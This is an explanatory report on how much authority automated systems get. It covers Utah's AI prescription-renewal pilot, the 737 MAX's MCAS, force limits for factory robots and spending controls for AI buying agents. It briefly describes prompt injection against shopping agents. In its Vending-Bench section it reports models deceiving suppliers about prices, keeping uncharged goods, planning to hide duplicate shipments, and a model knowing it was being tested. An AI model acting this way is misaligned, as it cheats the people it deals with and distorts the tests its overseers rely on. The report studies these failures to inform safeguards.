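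The remaining safeguard is the doctor, who has to approve each dose. In a 2025 study by Festor and colleagues, doctors in a simulated intensive care ward with a mannequin as the patient rejected 92% of unsafe AI recommendations and 29% of safe ones. They looked at the unsafe recommendations for longer but didn't check the patient's chart or monitor any more than usual.

The researchers had made these recommendations unsafe on purpose. Smaller errors are probably harder to catch, because doctors move towards the dose they are shown. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor for patients on a screen. Seeing the AI's suggestion changed their doses significantly, and adding an explanation made no further difference. Doctors may therefore accept a dose that is 30% too high, even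 if they would refuse a tenfold overdose.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In a Utah pilot, an AI decides whether to renew a prescription but may not change the dose. The pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to grant 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. It lists 192 permitted drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may not start a new prescription, alter a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

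Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. The case goes to a doctor if:

- Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.
- The information conflicts, the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines, or the patient may be having complications from the drug.
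- The patient or the pharmacist asks for a doctor.

The agreement also reduces the doctors' role in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals in total before they have to see a clinician.

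These numbers are small for detecting rare harm. If none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If none of all 1,250 did, it could still be as high as 0.24%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a different plan for the second phase, with the company checking only 10% of cases. If one renewal in 100 were harmful, a full review of 1,000 renewals would find about ten harmful ones, and a 10% sample would find about one.

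Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. By contrast, software that sets insulin doses needs clinical data and FDA clearance before patients can use it.

### What the pilot has reported

After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its AI and the doctors disagreed. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

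Fierce Healthcare reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these agreed 91% of the time. Either the first or a second doctor agreed in 97%. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered this overcautious in 31% of them. Out of 1,000 requests, these rates would mean:

- 720 recommended renewals, of which the first doctor would hold back about 65 and neither doctor would support about 22.
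- 280 requests passed to a doctor, about 87 of them unnecessarily.

The doctors who held back a renewal wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, judging each one on the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a diagnosis, the AI and the doctor would both miss it and count as agreeing. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that no information was missing, and missing information is the most likely source of harm. The American College of Physicians (2026) argues that agreement rates alone can't establish safety and that evaluations should look for important problems the AI missed. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, adds that doctors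 under pressure to work quickly may approve whatever the AI recommends. The state has started an independent evaluation.

### What a fixed dose leaves at risk

The right action may be to stop the drug. Lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on Utah's list, can injure a fetus at an ordinary dose, so renewing it for a woman who has become pregnant is a bad choice at any dose. The AI asks about recent medical events and could catch this, but only if the patient knows she is pregnant and says so. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a doctor may have stopped a drug or changed its dose at a recent visit while the old prescription still looks active in the dispensing data. The Surescripts check would catch a newer prescription, but a doctor doesn't write a new prescription to stop a drug.

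A fixed dose can also become too large without anyone changing it. With regular use, the average level of a drug in the blood is

amount absorbed per day / clearance,

where clearance is the volume of blood the body clears of the drug each day. Metformin, a diabetes drug, leaves the body almost entirely through the kidneys. If a patient's kidney function falls by half, the same tablets produce about twice the level in the blood. The agreement fixes the number of milligrams, but the effect depends on the patient.

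The memorandum says that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it also names kidney function as relevant to metformin, which is on the list, and proposes laboratory checks for several other listed drugs:

| Drug | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding before every renewal; 30 days at first; doctor's visit at about day 90, then twice a year; current laboratory results |
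| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Doctor's visit at day 60, then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Blood test within 30 days of the first renewal; doctor's visit at day 90 |

It would also bar the AI from renewing short, tapering courses of steroids, because a renewal would restart treatment that should have ended. Most of the proposals limit how long a patient can continue before someone takes a measurement, and none lets the AI adjust the dose. The state later told the medical board, in slides titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that one drug, presumably flecainide, had come off the list.

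Keeping the AI from changing doses is probably right while it lacks laboratory results, but it also prevents the AI from making the small correction a doctor might make. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April, argued that a renewal is a time to adjust the dose and look for side effects, and that patients who skip this may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. An AI that may only renew or escalate can prevent this harm only by recognizing that something has changed and escalating the case.

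The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that a doctor still reviewed every renewal. The state's later memorandum adds that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny too. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone, and about 22% of adults in the state have no regular primary care provider. Refusing a renewal can also harm patients by leaving them without medicine. But the memorandum acknowledges that missing records matter most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or see a doctor by video, without requiring either.

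### From renewals to first prescriptions

Doctronic would like to add drugs to the list, including some injections, once the system has proved safe. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz has also said the company can tune the AI to approve more renewals. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted system with less scrutiny than the system faced at the start. Tuning the AI to send fewer renewal requests to a doctor would be one such change. Doses and the list of drugs would stay the same, but the AI would renew more prescriptions that a doctor might have stopped.

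Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has also allowed another company, Nolla Health, to use AI to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors. This is a broader decision than a renewal, because a first prescription has no earlier dose to copy and someone has to choose the strength as well as the drug.

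## Flight-control authority and the Boeing 737 MAX

The software that contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX followed fixed rules and contained no AI. It is still a useful comparison because aviation has the longest experience in deciding how much force a machine may apply. Engineers use the term "control authority" for how far an automatic system may move a control surface or actuator, and often give it as a percentage of the control's full range.

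### Keeping the machine weaker than the pilot

Limited-authority design restricts how far an automatic system can move a control, so that the pilot can overcome the system's worst failure. Helicopters tend to drift out of level flight, so many have a stability system that adds small, quick corrections to the pilot's commands. On the US Army's Black Hawk, this system can move the controls by about 10% of their range in either direction.

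Suppose the control runs from 0 to 100 and level flight needs 50. A fault drives the stability system to +10 and holds it there. The pilot moves the stick to 40, which brings the total back to 50, and can still command anything from 10 to 100. If the system had 60% authority, the same fault would add 60, and the pilot couldn't get back to level flight even with the stick at 0.

The 10% limit applies to the system's position, not to each movement it makes. Once the system is at +10%, further commands in the same direction have no effect, so the limit also caps the combined effect of repeated commands. However, a sudden 10% push close to the ground could still cause a crash before the pilot corrects it.

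### Why the 737 MAX had MCAS

The software on the 737 MAX was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The American aviation regulator, FAA (2020), explains that the MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat higher and farther forward. In some unusual conditions, such as near a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. MCAS corrected the feel by pushing the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too high. It activated only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were up.

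MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally trim the stabilizer, or adjust it with switches, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. The column moves the elevator, a smaller surface hinged to the back of the stabilizer. If the stabilizer tilts far enough, the elevator can't counteract it.

An earlier version of MCAS, on Boeing's KC-46 military tanker, was much closer to a limited-authority design. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the tanker's MCAS moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. It used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, and a pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick. The MAX's version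 used one sensor, could activate repeatedly and didn't stop when the pilot pulled back.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed the MAX's MCAS for high speeds and limited it to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft's approval, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near stalls at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS still pushed the nose down, but it could now move the stabilizer about four times as far.

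The effect increased somewhat less than the number of degrees did. The FAA points out that control surfaces are less effective at low speed, so it takes a larger movement to get the same effect as at high speed. But the stabilizer stays where MCAS leaves it, so if the nose drops and the aircraft speeds up, a movement that had a moderate effect at low speed has a much stronger one.

The larger limit also made safety depend on how quickly pilots reacted. Boeing assumed they would respond to a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) notes that at this rate, the stabilizer would move only a little over 1 degree in four seconds. The table extends that calculation to both limits, assuming the same rate.

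| Limit on one command | Time to reach it | Movement after 4 seconds | Movement after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 degrees | 2.2 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 0.6 degrees |
| 2.5 degrees | 9.3 seconds | 1.1 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

With the lower limit, a false command would have ended before the pilot was expected to respond, so a slow response would not have increased the movement. A pilot who took ten seconds to respond under the higher limit would face more than twice the movement Boeing had assumed.

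The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to stop a runaway stabilizer in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". That test seems to have involved a stabilizer that kept moving until someone cut its power, so it doesn't show that a single 0.6-degree command was dangerous. Boeing cited the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that the company told the FAA.

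### An assessment made for a smaller movement

Aircraft makers rate each failure by its consequences, and a more severe rating requires more analysis and stronger safeguards. Indonesia's accident investigators found that MCAS's higher limit produced much more movement than the original safety assessment had specified (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019). An assessment of a 0.6-degree fault can't show that a 2.5-degree fault is safe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing hadn't consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS changed.

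Boeing rated a false MCAS command in normal flight as "major", which is two steps below "catastrophic". AirInsight, an aviation news site, quotes the Indonesian finding that this rating didn't require a more rigorous analysis. AirlineRatings reports that, because of the rating, Boeing didn't test the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator or look at repeated false activations. Those were the tests most likely to show that the rating was too low.

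Boeing rated the same failure one step higher, as "hazardous", if it happened during rarer and more extreme manoeuvres. The probability of such a failure had to be no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions, so a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing could pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this wasn't a standard way to meet the requirement.

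The FAA didn't catch the problem, partly because different groups each received only some of the information about MCAS. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Boeing's programme leaders approved the larger version, Boeing asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee couldn't establish whether the Boeing pilot who made the request knew about it either. Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. But the official certification plans didn't describe the expansion. Even Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

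### How repeated commands added up

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally. These sensors are exposed to birds and to equipment at the gate. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failing. Another engineer wrote in 2016 that MCAS would shut down if the data were faulty, but it didn't shut down in either crash.

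The 2.5-degree limit applied to each command separately, starting from wherever the stabilizer already was. When a pilot trimmed the nose back up, even very briefly, and released the switch, MCAS reset. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS could issue another full command.

If a pilot reversed 1 degree of each 2.5-degree command, the stabilizer would end each round 1.5 degrees further out of position. After three rounds it would be off by 4.5 degrees, although no command had exceeded the limit. Small trades added up in the same way at Knight Capital, but on the 737 MAX the pilot's corrections also triggered the next command.

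Boeing had considered repeated MCAS activations during development and judged them no worse than a single one. That would be true if pilots fully reversed each command before the next one arrived, and Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would immediately trim away heavy control forces. The pilot was therefore the only limit on the cumulative effect of repeated activations. In June 2016, a Boeing engineer warned that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but didn't consider this a safety issue. Two days later, a review meeting decided against a redesign.

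Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after four activations, killing 157. According to the House committee, Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that two uncorrected activations made the control column too heavy to move.

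### What had to change before the MAX could fly again

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash and allowed it to return to service in November 2020. The agency required three changes to how MCAS used its authority, but did not change the largest single command MCAS could give.

| | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Two, compared with each other |
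| Largest single command | 2.5 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Repeated commands | Possible after each trim correction | One activation each time the angle becomes too high |
| Total movement | No limit that protected the pilot's control | Stops while the pilot can still control pitch with the column alone |

If the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose that threshold because sensors on opposite sides of the nose give slightly different readings even when they work. A smaller error can therefore still reach MCAS. If the computer detects an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS continues with the other. A second failure on the same flight, which the FAA considers extremely improbable, could then cause at most one false activation.

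Pilots can still interrupt MCAS by trimming. It may resume when they release the trim switch, but all its movements during one high angle-of-attack event now count towards a single command. Once the angle has fallen, MCAS moves the stabilizer back, adjusting for any trimming by the pilot.

The limit on total movement compares the stabilizer's position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference becomes too large, MCAS automatically switches off for the rest of the flight. The FAA doesn't expect this limit to take effect, because the other changes should prevent repeated commands. Like an impact penalty, the limit depends on its baseline, which the computer resets after one minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight below the angle that triggers MCAS. The limit therefore applies to each episode separately, which seems reasonable because the crew has time to trim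 the aircraft in between.

Since the revised system can still move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees in one command, a movement of that size was unacceptable only in combination with a single sensor, unlimited repetition and a safety assessment made for 0.6 degrees. This supports the limited conclusion that a change of size alone can make an acceptable automatic action unacceptable, because safeguards that were adequate for the small action may not be adequate for the large one. The MAX isn't a pure example, since Boeing also widened the conditions in which MCAS could act. The old limit of 0.6 degrees might not have been safe either, since four uncorrected commands of that size come to 2.4 degrees, almost as much as one command under the new limit.

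### What a size limit would not have fixed

Boeing raised the limit on MCAS to deal with low-speed stalls. A lower limit would have left MCAS too weak for those stalls, and Boeing would have needed another way to make the aircraft handle properly at low speeds.

Limiting MCAS's authority would not have fixed the faulty sensor. An earlier repair had left the Lion Air aircraft's angle-of-attack sensor miscalibrated, and nobody noticed. Its false readings also set off a stall warning and caused incorrect airspeed and altitude displays. The crew would have faced these problems even if MCAS had never moved the stabilizer. An alert that the two sensors disagreed should have been standard on every MAX, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

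Most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, a different crew met the same fault and landed safely. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, a third pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving, and the captain cut power to the automatic trim. When he restored the power, the nose dropped again, so he cut the power again and left it off for the rest of the flight. His written report left out both the stabilizer's movement and the use of the cut-off switches, so the next crew had no warning of either.

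The FAA therefore also required new pilot training, eight new or revised procedures, a working disagreement alert and a test of the sensors on every aircraft. Boeing separated some of the stabilizer's wiring and made each of the two flight computers check the other's trim commands. The cross-check guards against a failure that a software limit can't reliably prevent, because a faulty computer might fail to apply its own limit. The *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*, from another aviation authority, says its investigation likewise began with MCAS but soon grew to cover the entire flight control system.

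Even so, a limit on total movement has an advantage over most of these measures because it works when the crew is confused. A pilot who doesn't know why the nose keeps dropping can still hold the aircraft level by pulling on the column.

### Force limits for robots that work beside people

Designers of factory robots that work beside people without a fence also have to limit how hard the machines can push. This limit depends on what a human body can tolerate rather than on what a person can overcome. ISO/TS 15066, a specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016, sets maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body, based largely on when contact starts to hurt. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes these limits.

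The limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, for a hand trapped between the robot and a hard surface, and 280 newtons for a brief knock from which the hand can recoil. The separate limit on pressure is necessary because the same force does more damage through a sharp corner than through a flat, padded surface.

To check a robot, testers put a measuring device where a collision could happen and let the robot run into it. The device contains a spring about as stiff as the relevant body part, with a soft layer in place of skin. One sensor records the force, and a pressure-sensitive film or sheet shows how the force spreads over the surface.

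Designers can estimate a safe speed beforehand. In the specification's simplified model, the peak force of a brief collision is

F = v√(μk),

where v is the speed of the robot relative to the person and k is the stiffness of the body part. μ combines the moving masses of the robot (m_r) and the body part (m_b) as 1/(1/m_r + 1/m_b). Suppose the robot's moving mass is 10 kilograms. With the specification's values for a hand (0.6 kilograms and 75 newtons per millimetre), the robot reaches 280 newtons at about 1.4 metres per second. The chest has the same force limit but much more mass behind it (40 kilograms, with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre), so the robot has to stay below about 0.6 metres per second.

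These limits cap the force that reaches the person, and they don't rely on anyone reacting within four seconds. But they don't make every task safe. A robot holding a knife can cause a serious injury with far less than 140 newtons, so the company that installs it has to assess the tool and the task as well as the arm.

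## Spending limits for AI agents that buy

An AI agent can buy the wrong thing without exceeding its spending limit, so people who let an agent shop for them have to restrict both what it buys and how much it pays. As of late 2026, they can sign a permission for a particular purchase, use a card token (a restricted stand-in for a card number), or give the agent an account with a fixed sum in it.

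### One purchase under AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which instructions in text that an agent reads, such as a product page, take control of the agent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* therefore treats every language model as a possible attacker. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary program code to check each permission, even at a company that otherwise uses AI to handle its orders.

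The permission consists of two signed records called mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods, and the payment mandate covers the money. Both start out open, meaning that they contain conditions, and the agent later adds closed versions with the exact purchase. In the documentation's example, an agent buys limited-edition sneakers while the user is away:

1. The agent drafts open mandates that allow one pair of these sneakers, from one merchant, for at most $200.
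2. A wallet app or similar program shows the mandates to the user and signs them once the user has approved, for example with a fingerprint. No language model may run this step. The mandates expire after an hour, and only this agent can use them.
3. The agent puts the sneakers in a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout with the price, $199.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout.
5. The credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet, checks the price against the maximum and the merchant against the permitted list. It then issues a payment token.
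6. The merchant checks the goods against the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.

Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of a related standard for online ordering, requires the checkout mandate to include the merchant's whole signed checkout. This makes it hard for either side to dispute the price later.

The $200 maximum is in the payment mandate, and the merchant normally receives only the checkout mandate. This protects the user, because a merchant that knew the maximum could raise its price to match. A merchant that processes its own payments may still see the maximum.

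If the merchant changes the price before payment, it must reject the closed mandates because they no longer match its latest checkout. The agent can then sign new ones. If the new price is $195, the purchase goes through without the user, but if it is $205, the credential provider refuses to issue a token. The provider or the merchant can then bring the user back to approve the purchase.

AP2's documentation is inconsistent about units. *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum for one purchase in cents, but one example gives it as 100.50. The example total budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. If one program wrote a $1,000 budget in cents and another read the number as dollars, the limit would become $100,000.

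### Card tokens and prepaid balances

Card networks can also restrict what an agent pays. Under AP2, the credential provider may send the payment mandate to the network and get back a token that works only for that purchase. Visa puts more of the responsibility on the company that offers the agent. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide by the law firm Goodwin, that company must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, enforce controls that match them and keep records of each transaction.

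A prepaid balance is a simpler kind of cumulative limit, because the agent can't spend money that isn't in the account. It caps total spending only if no more money enters the account. The gambling models could bet their winnings, and a shopping agent may also be able to spend refunds, sales income or gifts.

### Why a cap on each purchase doesn't limit the total

According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, a mandate's conditions keep the worst case "strictly bounded" even if the agent chooses badly. That is true of a single purchase, but the worst-case total depends on how many purchases the agent can make.

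Suppose the shop lets an AI order supplies with a cap of $200 per purchase. The AI starts four sub-agents, which are further AI agents that each do part of the job, and each one orders from three suppliers. Every order goes through, but the confirmation gets lost, so the sub-agent orders again. The shop could then spend

4 sub-agents × 3 suppliers × 2 attempts × $200 = $4,800,

or 24 times the cap, without any purchase exceeding it.

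Limits per supplier help, but an agent can keep to each one and still overspend in total. The payments company Dakota offers caps for each payee and for all of an agent's payments together. Its documentation warns that software that reads only the payee caps could schedule payments well past the overall limit. Dakota also counts each scheduled payment against the budget for the period when it is due, so an agent can't commit the same money twice.

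AP2 also lets a user set a cumulative limit by signing a reusable payment mandate with a total budget. Whoever checks the payments must keep a running total. But each budget applies to only one mandate, so a user who signs five mandates for $1,000 each has allowed $5,000. AP2 also doesn't specify how one agent would pass a mandate to another, which matters for sub-agents.

When a mandate is meant for a single purchase, the agent's own software provides much of the protection against buying twice. It must not sign a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it, which keeps a confused or manipulated language model from ordering twice. The check wouldn't help if the developer had written that code badly. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases,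 but the protocol doesn't require them to.

### Reserving money before spending it

Agents that share a budget can overspend it when they use it at the same time. If three sub-agents each see $500 remaining and each spend $200, they spend $600 in total. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an internet standard, and it expires in March 2027.

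Under the draft, every agent that draws on the budget must use the same central record, where

remaining = total − consumed − reserved.

An agent must reserve money before it places an order. Just before the order goes out, the system marks the reserved money as consumed. If the system can prove that the order never went out, it releases the money. If the outcome is unknown, the money stays consumed. The table shows three sub-agents that each try to spend $200 from a $500 budget.

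| Event | Consumed | Reserved | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $0 | $500 |
| A and B each reserve $200 | $0 | $400 | $100 |
| C asks for $200 and gets a refusal | $0 | $400 | $100 |
| A crashes before sending its order | $0 | $200 | $300 |
| B sends its order but gets no reply | $200 | $0 | $300 |
| C asks again and reserves $200 | $200 | $200 | $100 |

Every order has an identification number, and the record accepts each number only once, so a sub-agent that retries with the same number can't order twice. If it wrongly uses a new number, the second order comes out of the same $500.

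The main agent can also give a sub-agent its own budget, but the amount comes out of the main agent's budget. If it gives two sub-agents $150 each, it has $200 left. Schrock also requires every budget to state its currency and number of decimal places, which would prevent the confusion between cents and dollars.

The guarantee holds only within one central record. If two payment services keep separate records of the same $500 budget, the agents could spend $1,000. The system can also block useful purchases. If B's order never reached the supplier, the shop has lost $200 of its budget without spending anything. Schrock accepts this because returning the money to the budget could let someone spend it twice. Schrock also doesn't claim that an authorized purchase is safe or lawful, since agents can stay within the budget and still make bad purchases.

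### How models behave with a shop's money

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claude lost money and that employees talked it into selling items, especially tungsten cubes, far below cost. Selling the cubes at an ordinary price would have done no harm, so the mistake was the price rather than the decision to sell. A minimum selling price would have prevented these sales, but a cap on purchases would not.

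The shop limited order size only through an instruction. In *Project Vend*, the programmer Willison shows that the model's prompt included an inventory figure of about 30 of each product and an instruction not to order far more than that. The instruction by itself could not block a larger order or warn anyone about it.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and tools later made the shop profitable, although people could still manipulate it. Futurism reports that in a similar trial at a newspaper's offices, an AI with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. These were bad purchases for an office kiosk, even at a fair price.

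Andon Labs also runs a simulated version. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the original, in which even models that usually made a profit had runs that went wrong, for example because they forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine, and scores it by its final bank balance.

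Recent models handle the money far better. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November, partly because its orders were too small to get wholesale prices. Caps prevent the opposite error, orders that are too large. The model knew it was taking a test and had read the paper about it, so it might order differently in a real shop.

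The models' dishonesty in these tests is more worrying than their spending. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. These actions reduce spending or leave it unchanged, so no spending limit would prevent them. A tight budget could make such dishonesty more useful to an AI judged only by its bank balance.

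A trial with real money in late 2026 went worse. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that three models each started five businesses, each with $1,000 and a debit card. All 15 lost money. The table summarizes the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Average loss | Range of losses | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18–$254 | 0 |
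| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95–$503 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130–$311 | 1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won by spending the least, and an AI that spent nothing would have beaten it. The models lost only 18% of their combined $15,000, so they didn't spend wildly. They lost money mostly because few people wanted what they sold, although 77 hours is too short to tell whether the advertising would have paid off.

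### Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 gift

The clearest sizing error came from Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet and a social media account. In February 2026, it tried to give a stranger about $300 worth of a token but sent about 52 million tokens.

Reports agree on roughly how many tokens the agent sent but not on what they were worth. Its developer, pashpashpash, gives the value in the title of *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. SolanaFloor's *AI Agent Accidentally Gifts Entire $441K Memecoin Holdings* gives a similar figure, but Sikder (2026) puts the value at about $250,000 in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*. The recipient reportedly sold everything within about 15 minutes but got only $40,000, probably because there weren't enough buyers.

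ForkLog reported an early theory that the agent had misplaced a decimal point and sent 52.439 million tokens instead of 52,439. The developer's explanation is more convincing because it draws on the agent's own records. Strangers had created the token in the agent's name and given the agent 5% of the supply. The agent's session then crashed because a tool's name was too long, and the developer had to start a new one. The agent read its old conversations and relearned its habit of giving tokens to people who asked for money, but it did not learn that it already owned millions of them. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all.

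The developer had allowed gifts of a few hundred dollars, so sending a gift was acceptable and only the amount was wrong. A hard cap of $500 per transfer would have blocked this one at any of its reported values. But a dollar cap needs a reliable price, which a thinly traded token may not have. Citigroup's failed data feed caused similar trouble. A check that the agent was sending no more tokens than it had just bought would have worked without a price.

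The developer had put only $50,000 in the wallet, but the loss was larger because strangers had added tokens worth several times as much.

### Who bears the loss

When an agent spends more than its user intended, who bears the loss in the United States depends on how the agent paid, as Goodwin explains.

| Payment | Main rule | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account | Regulation E | The user who gave the agent access, unless the bank had been told that the access had ended |
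| Consumer credit card | Regulation Z | The user, if the agent had actual or apparent authority; in practice the merchant, if the user successfully disputes the goods |
| Commercial payment or any wire transfer | Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | The customer, if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith |

These rules mostly protect banks. Whether the user can recover the money from the company that runs the agent depends instead on the contract and on what the user told the agent. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch a connection. The price is within the limit, but the ticket may be useless. Courts would have to decide case by case whether the user had authorized the purchase.

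Signed mandates would provide better evidence but wouldn't determine who pays. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. If the agent buys one anyway, the company that runs the agent may have a record of the instruction not to buy, and the shop and the payment service may have accurate records of the order and the charge. But nothing in those records links the charge to the user's task. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep records, but it wouldn't expressly require those records to be linked across companies.

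EU law gives consumers more protection against an unexpected amount. Under the second Payment Services Directive (2015), a bank must generally refund a payment that the customer didn't authorize, although a customer who was grossly negligent can lose this right. For a payment through a merchant, such as a card payment, the customer can claim a refund within eight weeks if they hadn't agreed to an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. A separate EU rule lets consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, which helps when the agent bought the wrong thing.

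The directive predates AI agents, so how it applies to them is uncertain. A payment above a signed maximum would probably count as unauthorized, but a $199 payment under a $200 maximum probably wouldn't, even if the user had hoped to pay $120.

### When tight limits cost more

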